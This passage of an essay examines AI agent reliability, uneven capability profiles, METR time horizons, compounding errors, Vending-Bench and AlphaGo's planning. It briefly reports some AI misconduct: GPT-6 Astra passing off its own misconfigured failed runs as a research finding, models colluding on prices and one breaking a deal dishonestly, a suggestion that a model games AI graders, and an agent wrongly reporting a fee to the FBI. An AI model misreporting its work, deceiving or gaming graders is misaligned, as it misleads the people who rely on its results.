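*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, provides more recent evidence on both wording and repetition. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, where an agent handles bookings and refunds for an airline's customers. Each agent tried every task five times in the original wording, and the researchers also tested five paraphrases of each task. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Some variation remained, partly because rounding varies slightly with how busy the servers are.

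They measured the consistency of results as

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeeded. A task that an agent always solves, or never solves, contributes 1, and a task it solves half the time contributes 0. An agent with a 90 percent chance on every task would get 0.64.

Consistency was low for all the models. A broader reliability score, which also covered robustness and how well agents predicted their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on every run but in a different order.

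Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. But the formula gives a perfect score to a model that fails every task every time, so consistency in a weak model is less impressive. The broader score also falls when an agent takes different steps or uses different amounts of computing on each run, even if the result is always right. Many users would care about the low consistency of the results but not about these differences.

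To measure sensitivity to wording, the researchers divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, and the latest generally did modestly better. Oddly, many still had trouble when a request was merely rephrased, though most coped well with broken tools and renamed data fields. The measure may understate the problem because new failures and new successes cancel out in the average.

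Newer models may be more reliable. Sobel (2026), in *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, reports that the first-attempt success rate of Anthropic's model on 26 coding tasks rose from 53 to 71 percent between those two versions, and that one kind of mid-run failure nearly disappeared. The test is small, and it comes from Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and evaluating models.

### A profile of ten abilities

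Comparing an AI's performance across fields requires a list of the abilities a general intelligence should have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human ability tests. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and allots up to ten points to each of ten abilities.

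| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storage, meaning that neither could keep what it learned, whether a story, a procedure or a correction from its user. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and search tools "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. On Greg Brockman's view, a model with a good file of notes would deserve some of the points for storage.

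The total depends heavily on the method of averaging. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while retaining nothing, and that the framework tests each system only once. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can hide a critical failure. A reader commenting on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) cites a later rescoring that penalizes uneven profiles and puts GPT-5 at roughly 24 percent. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the total zero. Milder penalties give a total between zero and the ordinary average.

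The change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is more informative than either model's total score. GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, storage, vision and hearing, and OpenAI had raised all of these except storage by GPT-5. A company can train a model to understand images or solve puzzles before releasing it, but can't train it in advance on what a user will tell it next month. So the zero for storage results from how companies release models, while the other three look more like ordinary gaps in training.

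Differences between the best models of late 2026 also seem to come from training. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering. If every model lacked the same general ability, one would expect them all to be weak in the same areas, but here the weak area depends on the company.

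A new model can also be worse than older ones at some tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it led an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* notes that the model did worse than several older models on a banking test and scored 45 percent on avoiding invented answers, compared with 64 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

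### New mathematics and office work

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

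The model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems. That figure is hard to interpret as a measure of consistency, because nobody knows how many of the other problems anyone could solve at present. The withdrawn manuscripts look more like Hassabis's example, because a sign error is an elementary mistake in the middle of advanced work. But human mathematicians make sign errors too, and three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number.

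Inconsistency matters less in mathematics because a good checker can discard the failures. A model that proves a theorem once in a hundred attempts has still proved it. About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Office work seldom has such a checker. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, studies of data centers and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace, and one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's.

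Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October results, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

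Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's benchmark index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. On Epoch's own work, however, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65 percent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analyzing a data center.

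A model can meet 82 percent of the requirements and still complete none of the tasks. If a task had 20 requirements, and the model had an 82 percent chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all 20 only about 2 percent of the time. To complete the task half the time, it would need to meet each requirement about 97 percent of the time. Errors accumulate in the same way over the steps of a long task. A low completion rate can therefore result from small weaknesses in many places, and is not by itself evidence of one large missing ability.

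### Where the unevenness comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues note that models are strongest in areas with vast training data, such as general knowledge, writing and mathematics. *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, showed how closely performance can follow the data. The researchers asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that uses the same procedure for every message. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. A person who had mastered the cipher would find the unlikely sentence a little harder to read, but would decode it in the same way. GPT-4 was apparently combining the procedure with guesses about what people usually write, which also helps explain why unusual wording could lead it to make mistakes.

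Training rewards are also uneven. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check an answer automatically, so developers have trained their models heavily on mathematics and code. A clear chart or a sensible choice of experiment is much harder to reward. This fits Epoch's results well, because the company pays people to judge the qualities that an automatic check would miss.

Some elementary mistakes come from the way text is split into tokens, though this doesn't explain others, such as misreading a cluttered chart. The word "strawberry" may reach a model as three pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned how each piece is spelled. Long numbers can also be split in awkward places. These mistakes resemble optical illusions more than failures of reasoning, and a model can avoid many of them by spelling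 the word out or running a short program.

Poor self-checking explains more, because a model that could reliably recognize its own bad answers could discard them and try again. On SRE-Bench, that ability alone would raise Astra's score from 88.0 percent to 99.2 percent with four attempts. Rabanser and colleagues tested a similar ability by asking agents after each task how confident they were. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they hadn't become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse. An agent that solves 80 tasks out of 100 and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help identify the 20 wrong answers.

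Epoch's November results support the same conclusion. In the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes a similar problem outside research. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself.

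### One missing ability or many small gaps

If performance were uneven only because training was too narrow, gaps should close as developers broaden it, and many have. By November, successors to models that had scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March were scoring near 100 percent. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Mollick, who helped run the 2023 experiment with consultants, thinks the jaggedness of the best models is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". If he is right, the example Hassabis gave in New Delhi is already becoming outdated.

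Hassabis could reply that developers are fixing some weaknesses while others appear, and GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted, a weakness he thought models no longer had. It also scored 65 percent on Epoch's work, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, while Fable's score rose from 65 percent with version 5.1 to 82 percent with version 5.2. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable improved greatly at this work within weeks and Astra did not improve, although both did better on the benchmark index.

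That pattern counts against the idea that general progress automatically carries over to everything else. But Fable's improvement also counts against the idea that judgment on open-ended work requires a breakthrough, unless Anthropic made one without announcing it. The simplest explanation is that the two companies trained their models for different things. Mowshowitz complains that Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would value, which suggests that it may have been trained partly to do that.

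Self-checking is the best candidate for a missing general ability, because weaknesses in it appear in research, design and writing, and in models from more than one company. But "missing" is probably too strong. Newer models are better calibrated, and on τ-bench they are better at telling success from failure. Self-checking may instead be hard to train, because a developer needs to know the right answer to reward a model for doubting a wrong one. There is a stronger case that long-term storage is missing altogether, but that is another of the gaps Hassabis names, and it would not explain why a model fails a reworded arithmetic problem.

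### Human experts are uneven too

People are specialists too. A surgeon may be unable to read a balance sheet, and nobody concludes that the surgeon lacks general intelligence. Wording also affects people's choices. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of participants chose the safer of two responses to an epidemic when the researchers described the results as lives saved, but only 22 percent chose it when they described the same results as deaths.

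Human experts are inconsistent too. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that experienced radiologists who judged chest X-rays normal or abnormal contradicted themselves 20 percent of the time when they saw the same picture again. By Rabanser and colleagues' formula, their consistency is 0.6, slightly lower than that of the agent that succeeds nine times out of ten at every task. If humans are the measure of general intelligence, as Hassabis says, perfect consistency is too high a standard.

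Hassabis said in New Delhi that a human expert who has mastered a hard problem does not fail easier versions of it. This claim is narrower and better than the general complaint about uneven performance. A surgeon who knows no accounting is not a counterexample, because accounting is not an easier version of surgery.

The claim needs some qualification because experts do make careless mistakes on easy problems, especially when they are tired, though they can usually see the mistake once someone points it out. Also, "easier" here means easier for people. Counting letters is easier than proving a theorem for anyone who sees letters, but the order of difficulty may be different for a model that processes text as tokens. A model that miscounts letters may therefore have failed at something that is hard for it, rather than at an easier version of what it has mastered.

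That defense may be fair to the model, but it doesn't help the people who use it. When they decide what to delegate, they expect that whoever can do what people find hard can also do what people find easier. An employer who has seen someone design a difficult experiment can reasonably assume that the person would notice if a bad setting had made a fifth of the runs return nothing. GPT-6 Astra mistook that same fault for a discovery, even though it held the record for mathematics on Epoch's index.

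## Whether models can plan and work over long periods

Demis Hassabis's example of a long plan was a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job ten years from now. The student has to make the plan by choosing a subject and finding out what the degree requires. The next four years of lectures, essays and exams are mostly spent carrying it out. If the industry the student is aiming for starts laying people off in the third year, the student has to notice and revise the plan.

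An AI system could be good at writing a plan but bad at sticking to it or telling when to abandon it. Current chatbots can write a sensible ten-year career plan in a minute, because people have published a great deal of career advice, but that doesn't show that they could follow it. Hassabis did not say in New Delhi which part current systems get wrong. He told Kantrowitz that people make long-term plans "quite effortlessly", but many people don't carry them out. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, nearly four in ten Americans who start college have no degree six years later.

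Researchers have mostly measured how well models carry out long tasks, because it is easier to check whether a task was finished than whether the plan was good.

### Measuring a task by how long people need

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon, in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task.

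METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Putting p = 0.8 into the formula gives the 80 percent horizon, h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and if β is 0.6 it is only about a tenth. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ a lot in how far anyone can rely on them.

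The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put the 50 percent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. It also found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

Growth has since been faster. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. This roughly matches the growth from 50 minutes to 40 hours in about a year and a half, which is a doubling about every 3.3 months, although METR changed the tasks in between.

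A horizon of one week refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model can run by itself. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The people METR times are new to each task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who already knew the code would need less time, so a model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR does try to choose tasks that are long in the sense Hassabis cares about. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried.

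### How much the longest horizons can bear

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its collection of 228 tasks, described in a January announcement (METR, 2026), included only 31 that took people eight hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates. Timing them properly would mean paying several experts to spend weeks on each.

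In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that correcting for errors in these lengths might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. The trend is therefore better established than any single horizon, although METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend too.

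The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Because some early growth in horizons was easy to achieve, the growth since 2025 is more impressive.

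Nearly all of this concerns software. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within AI research, ordinary work is harder for AI agents than the tests are. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that, without human help, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data like this with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For September,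 Naam's extrapolation gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Part of this startling contrast may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam also discusses. Suppose 15 percent of the jobs researchers give to agents can't be done, perhaps because an idea was wrong or some data did not exist. An agent would then have to complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed 80 percent of the time overall, and it might manage that only on very short jobs. Still, Naam is right that clean tests overstate what models can do. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

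### How small errors add up

Long tasks can be hard even if no single step is. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives n ln(p) = ln(0.5), so the number of steps it completes half the time is

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the number rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent to about 6,931. Each tenfold cut in the error rate therefore lets the model complete a task about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

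Yann LeCun used this kind of argument in 2023 to predict that language models were doomed, since with any error rate above zero, a long enough output eventually goes wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes a model's score on a test of single steps, but it makes the model useful for far longer tasks. The length of the tasks models can complete could therefore keep doubling while progress on short tests slows, without a new method of planning.

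The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar model to METR's data in 2025. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Success then decays like a radioactive material, with the 50 percent horizon as its half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The 80 percent horizon is about a third of h, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. Under this model, a system with a 40-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

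Newer results don't fit Ord's model well, though it is still a useful warning about headline horizons. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes. With a constant hazard, the 80 percent horizon would have been 93 minutes. METR also found that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, and failed every attempt at another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3 percent of the time. So most of these failures came from something about the particular task that GPT-5 could not do, rather than from bad luck at one of its steps.

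### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model got a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. In the main tests, the models had to answer without reasoning first.

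All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right. Yet even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so its accuracy per step must have been getting worse.

To find out whether the growing text or the model's own mistakes caused the decline, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then tested it at turn 100. Its accuracy had dropped somewhat even when the whole record was correct, and it dropped further with each increase in the share of errors. Larger models were less affected by the length, but not by the mistakes. The effect of the mistakes is plausible for a system trained to continue text in the likeliest way, because a wrong total is a fairly natural continuation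 of a list of wrong totals. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models ignored the old answers. When the researchers put many words into a single turn and required at least 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and these models are old. But the experiment is an example of a weakness that seemed fundamental to language models and disappeared with an existing training method.

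### When an agent can repair its mistakes

The compounding formula assumes that no mistake is ever corrected. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, its chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). If p is 99 percent and r is 90 percent, the effective accuracy is 99.9 percent, and the number of steps the agent can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693. Programming agents constantly correct their mistakes by running the code, reading the error message and trying again, which is probably one reason their horizons are so long.

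Models have to notice a mistake before they can repair it, and they are still bad at this when no error message appears. Some mistakes also cannot be undone, such as sending confidential figures to the wrong customer. And the formula treats all steps alike, although a few decisions in a long plan usually matter far more than the rest. If one of those decisions is wrong, getting every other step right may achieve little.

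People also correct some of the agents' mistakes. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes a day's work after one correction from a researcher is very useful, but its success doesn't show that it could stay on course for a month.

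### A year of running a shop

Vending-Bench, a simulated business, tests whether an agent can keep going without that help. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built it to find out whether an agent could make coherent decisions over a long period, co-founder Petersson (2026) recalls in *Vending-Bench*. In the original 2025 version, an agent ran a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices, none of which is difficult.

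Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, more than the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely, and in its worst run it ended with less than it started with. In one failed run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, could not stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. Other runs failed after agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them. They look more like the pattern Sinha and colleagues found, in which one false statement in the record leads to more.

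The successor, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, a figure it calculated rather than measured in human runs.

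In a competitive version this August, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy street in San Francisco and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the estimated human figure, though rivals presumably lowered what anyone could earn. The models started to coordinate prices once they learned of the competition. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which was dishonest but required predicting how the others would respond.

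Earlier models made mistakes such as reporting fees to the FBI, but leading models can now keep a business going for a simulated year. Their main weakness seems to be that they don't run it especially well. Yet the test requires less long-term planning than its length suggests. A bad price affects sales within days, so an agent could do quite well by planning only a week at a time.

Real shops are harder because customers are more inventive. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop at Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could research suppliers and handle requests, but lost money in the first phase because its mistakes compounded and customers exploited its discounts. The second phase went better, but a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles were all introduced together, so nobody can tell which of them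 helped.

### Who held the plan in two large rewrites

The longest impressive work by agents has been in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so it had an interest in publicizing the result. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

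The Bun engineer cannot have checked every line. Reading one line per second for eight hours would cover 28,800 lines, and Claude had to translate nearly 49,000 a day. Claude must therefore have handled most of the details, including how a change in one file affected others. Carrying out such a long task is an achievement far beyond the models of early 2025.

But much of the plan for a rewrite already exists. The old program defines what the new one has to do, and its division into files provides a rough list of steps. Engineers can run both versions and compare the results, so they can often spot a mistake within minutes. Neither project required an agent to discover halfway through that it was building the wrong thing.

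People did the long-term part of the planning, judging that the new version would be worth the effort over several years because it would be faster or easier to maintain. OpenAI divides the work similarly in its own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

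The rewrites also show that speed can take the place of foresight. A project that would have taken a team a year or two had to stay coherent for only a few months, and the Bun port for only 11 days. The company's strategy didn't change during those 11 days, and nobody left for another job. An agent that works fast enough can avoid much of the revision a human team would have to do. Speed doesn't help with plans that depend on slow events. For example, a model cannot find out this year what employers will want in 2036, however quickly it studies.

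### Reliability and memory, or something else

Dario Amodei thinks long plans need only more reliable steps, a good memory and training on longer tasks. If they needed a separate mechanism, such as Hassabis's world model, progress should stall at some length of task, and so far it has not. The length of task that models can complete has grown from under an hour to about a week, and the models still predict tokens and learn by reinforcement. Models also no longer tend to repeat their own errors, and this improvement did not require a separate planner.

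If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, models could do a 2,000-hour work year by about the middle of 2028. Even that would not by itself refute Hassabis, because time horizons measure the amount of work in a task, and the student's plan is hard mostly because of the wait. The four years of work could probably be done in less time, but the student has to choose a plan before knowing what the job market will be like.

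Work that depends on judgment is a better guide here, because it often takes a long time to find out whether a judgment was right. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So models are behind on judgment, but they are improving at it too, which would be surprising if they lacked the necessary mechanism altogether.

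Amodei attributes the slower progress to a shortage of quick feedback, which fits because developers may wait months to learn whether a research direction was good. People have the same difficulty and get around it partly by learning from other people's careers, many of which are described in the text that models train on. Models are therefore more likely to lack practice at long plans than the ability to make them, though this remains open for plans that take years.

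### Testing plans that take years

A direct test would take as long as the plan. By the time an agent had finished a four-year project, its developer would have replaced it many times, and the result would describe a model no longer in use. One outcome would also prove little, because good plans sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes work by luck. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 400 runs of each system to distinguish one whose plans succeed 60 percent of the time from one whose plans succeed 50 percent of the time.

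Shorter tests could examine parts of the problem. Researchers could give some agents an expert's plan for a long task and let others make their own. If models mainly lack reliability, both groups should start failing at about the same task length. If they are bad at planning, the agents with the expert's plan should do better, and their lead should grow as the tasks get longer.

A simulated business could also include an investment that loses money for nine months and pays off in the tenth. An agent that only reacts to weekly sales would never make the investment, or would abandon it in the third month. To test whether the agent can revise its plan, the designers could make the investment worthless halfway through in some runs and see whether the agent stops paying for it. The agent would have to persist through ordinary losses but respond to a real change, as the student must when the layoffs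 begin.

Any simulation is simpler than the world, and an agent may learn the simulation's quirks instead of learning to plan. Records of real projects would help reduce this problem. Andon Labs now has agents running cafes, stores and radio stations, and Petersson describes turning their operating histories into repeatable tests. In such a test, a new model could take over a business at the point where an earlier one made a costly decision. Researchers would know what the earlier decision led to, but they would still have to estimate the results of a different one.

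## How AlphaGo plans, and how its method has been joined to language models

Go players may wait a long time to find out whether a move was good. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo placed a stone so oddly that commentators first took it for a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of the match, Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. AlphaGo could not play out every continuation before choosing that move, so it relied on a method for judging unfinished games. Hassabis wants to give language models something similar.

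### Two networks and a search

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. That allows roughly 250¹⁵⁰ sequences, a number with about 360 digits, so no computer can examine them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two neural networks that make the problem manageable. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few plausible moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can stop looking ahead before the end of the game.

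DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from online games between people, until it could predict the player's next move 57 percent of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and improved through reinforcement learning, based on its wins and losses. The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

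The value network was harder to train. When the researchers trained it on whole human games, it memorized who had won each game, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same winner. They then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on only one position from each.

AlphaGo combines the two networks using Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree whose branches are possible moves, and the policy network gives each move a probability. The search starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. It scores that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game, in which a much cruder policy chooses all the moves. It then includes the score in the running average for every move on the path and starts again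 from the current position.

When the time for a move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has examined most often, because that move has kept looking good under closer examination. A move with a high average score may just have been lucky if AlphaGo has examined it only a few times.

### The rule for choosing what to examine

At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest score:

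score = Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, which we can read as its estimated chance of winning. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 visits. One move has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and 80 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. Another has a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.1 and 5 visits, so its score is 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.62. The program tries the second move next. Its average is lower so far, but five visits are too few to rule it out. If three more visits leave its average at 0.45, its score falls to about 0.56 and the program goes back to the first move.

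The policy network therefore matters most for moves that the search has barely examined, and the search results gradually outweigh it. Move 37 was an extreme case. AlphaGo estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it, but chose it after looking ahead.

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. According to Silver and colleagues, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov. AlphaGo won by choosing carefully which positions to evaluate, which is consistent with Hassabis's dislike of brute force in today's context windows.

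### Learning from its own searches

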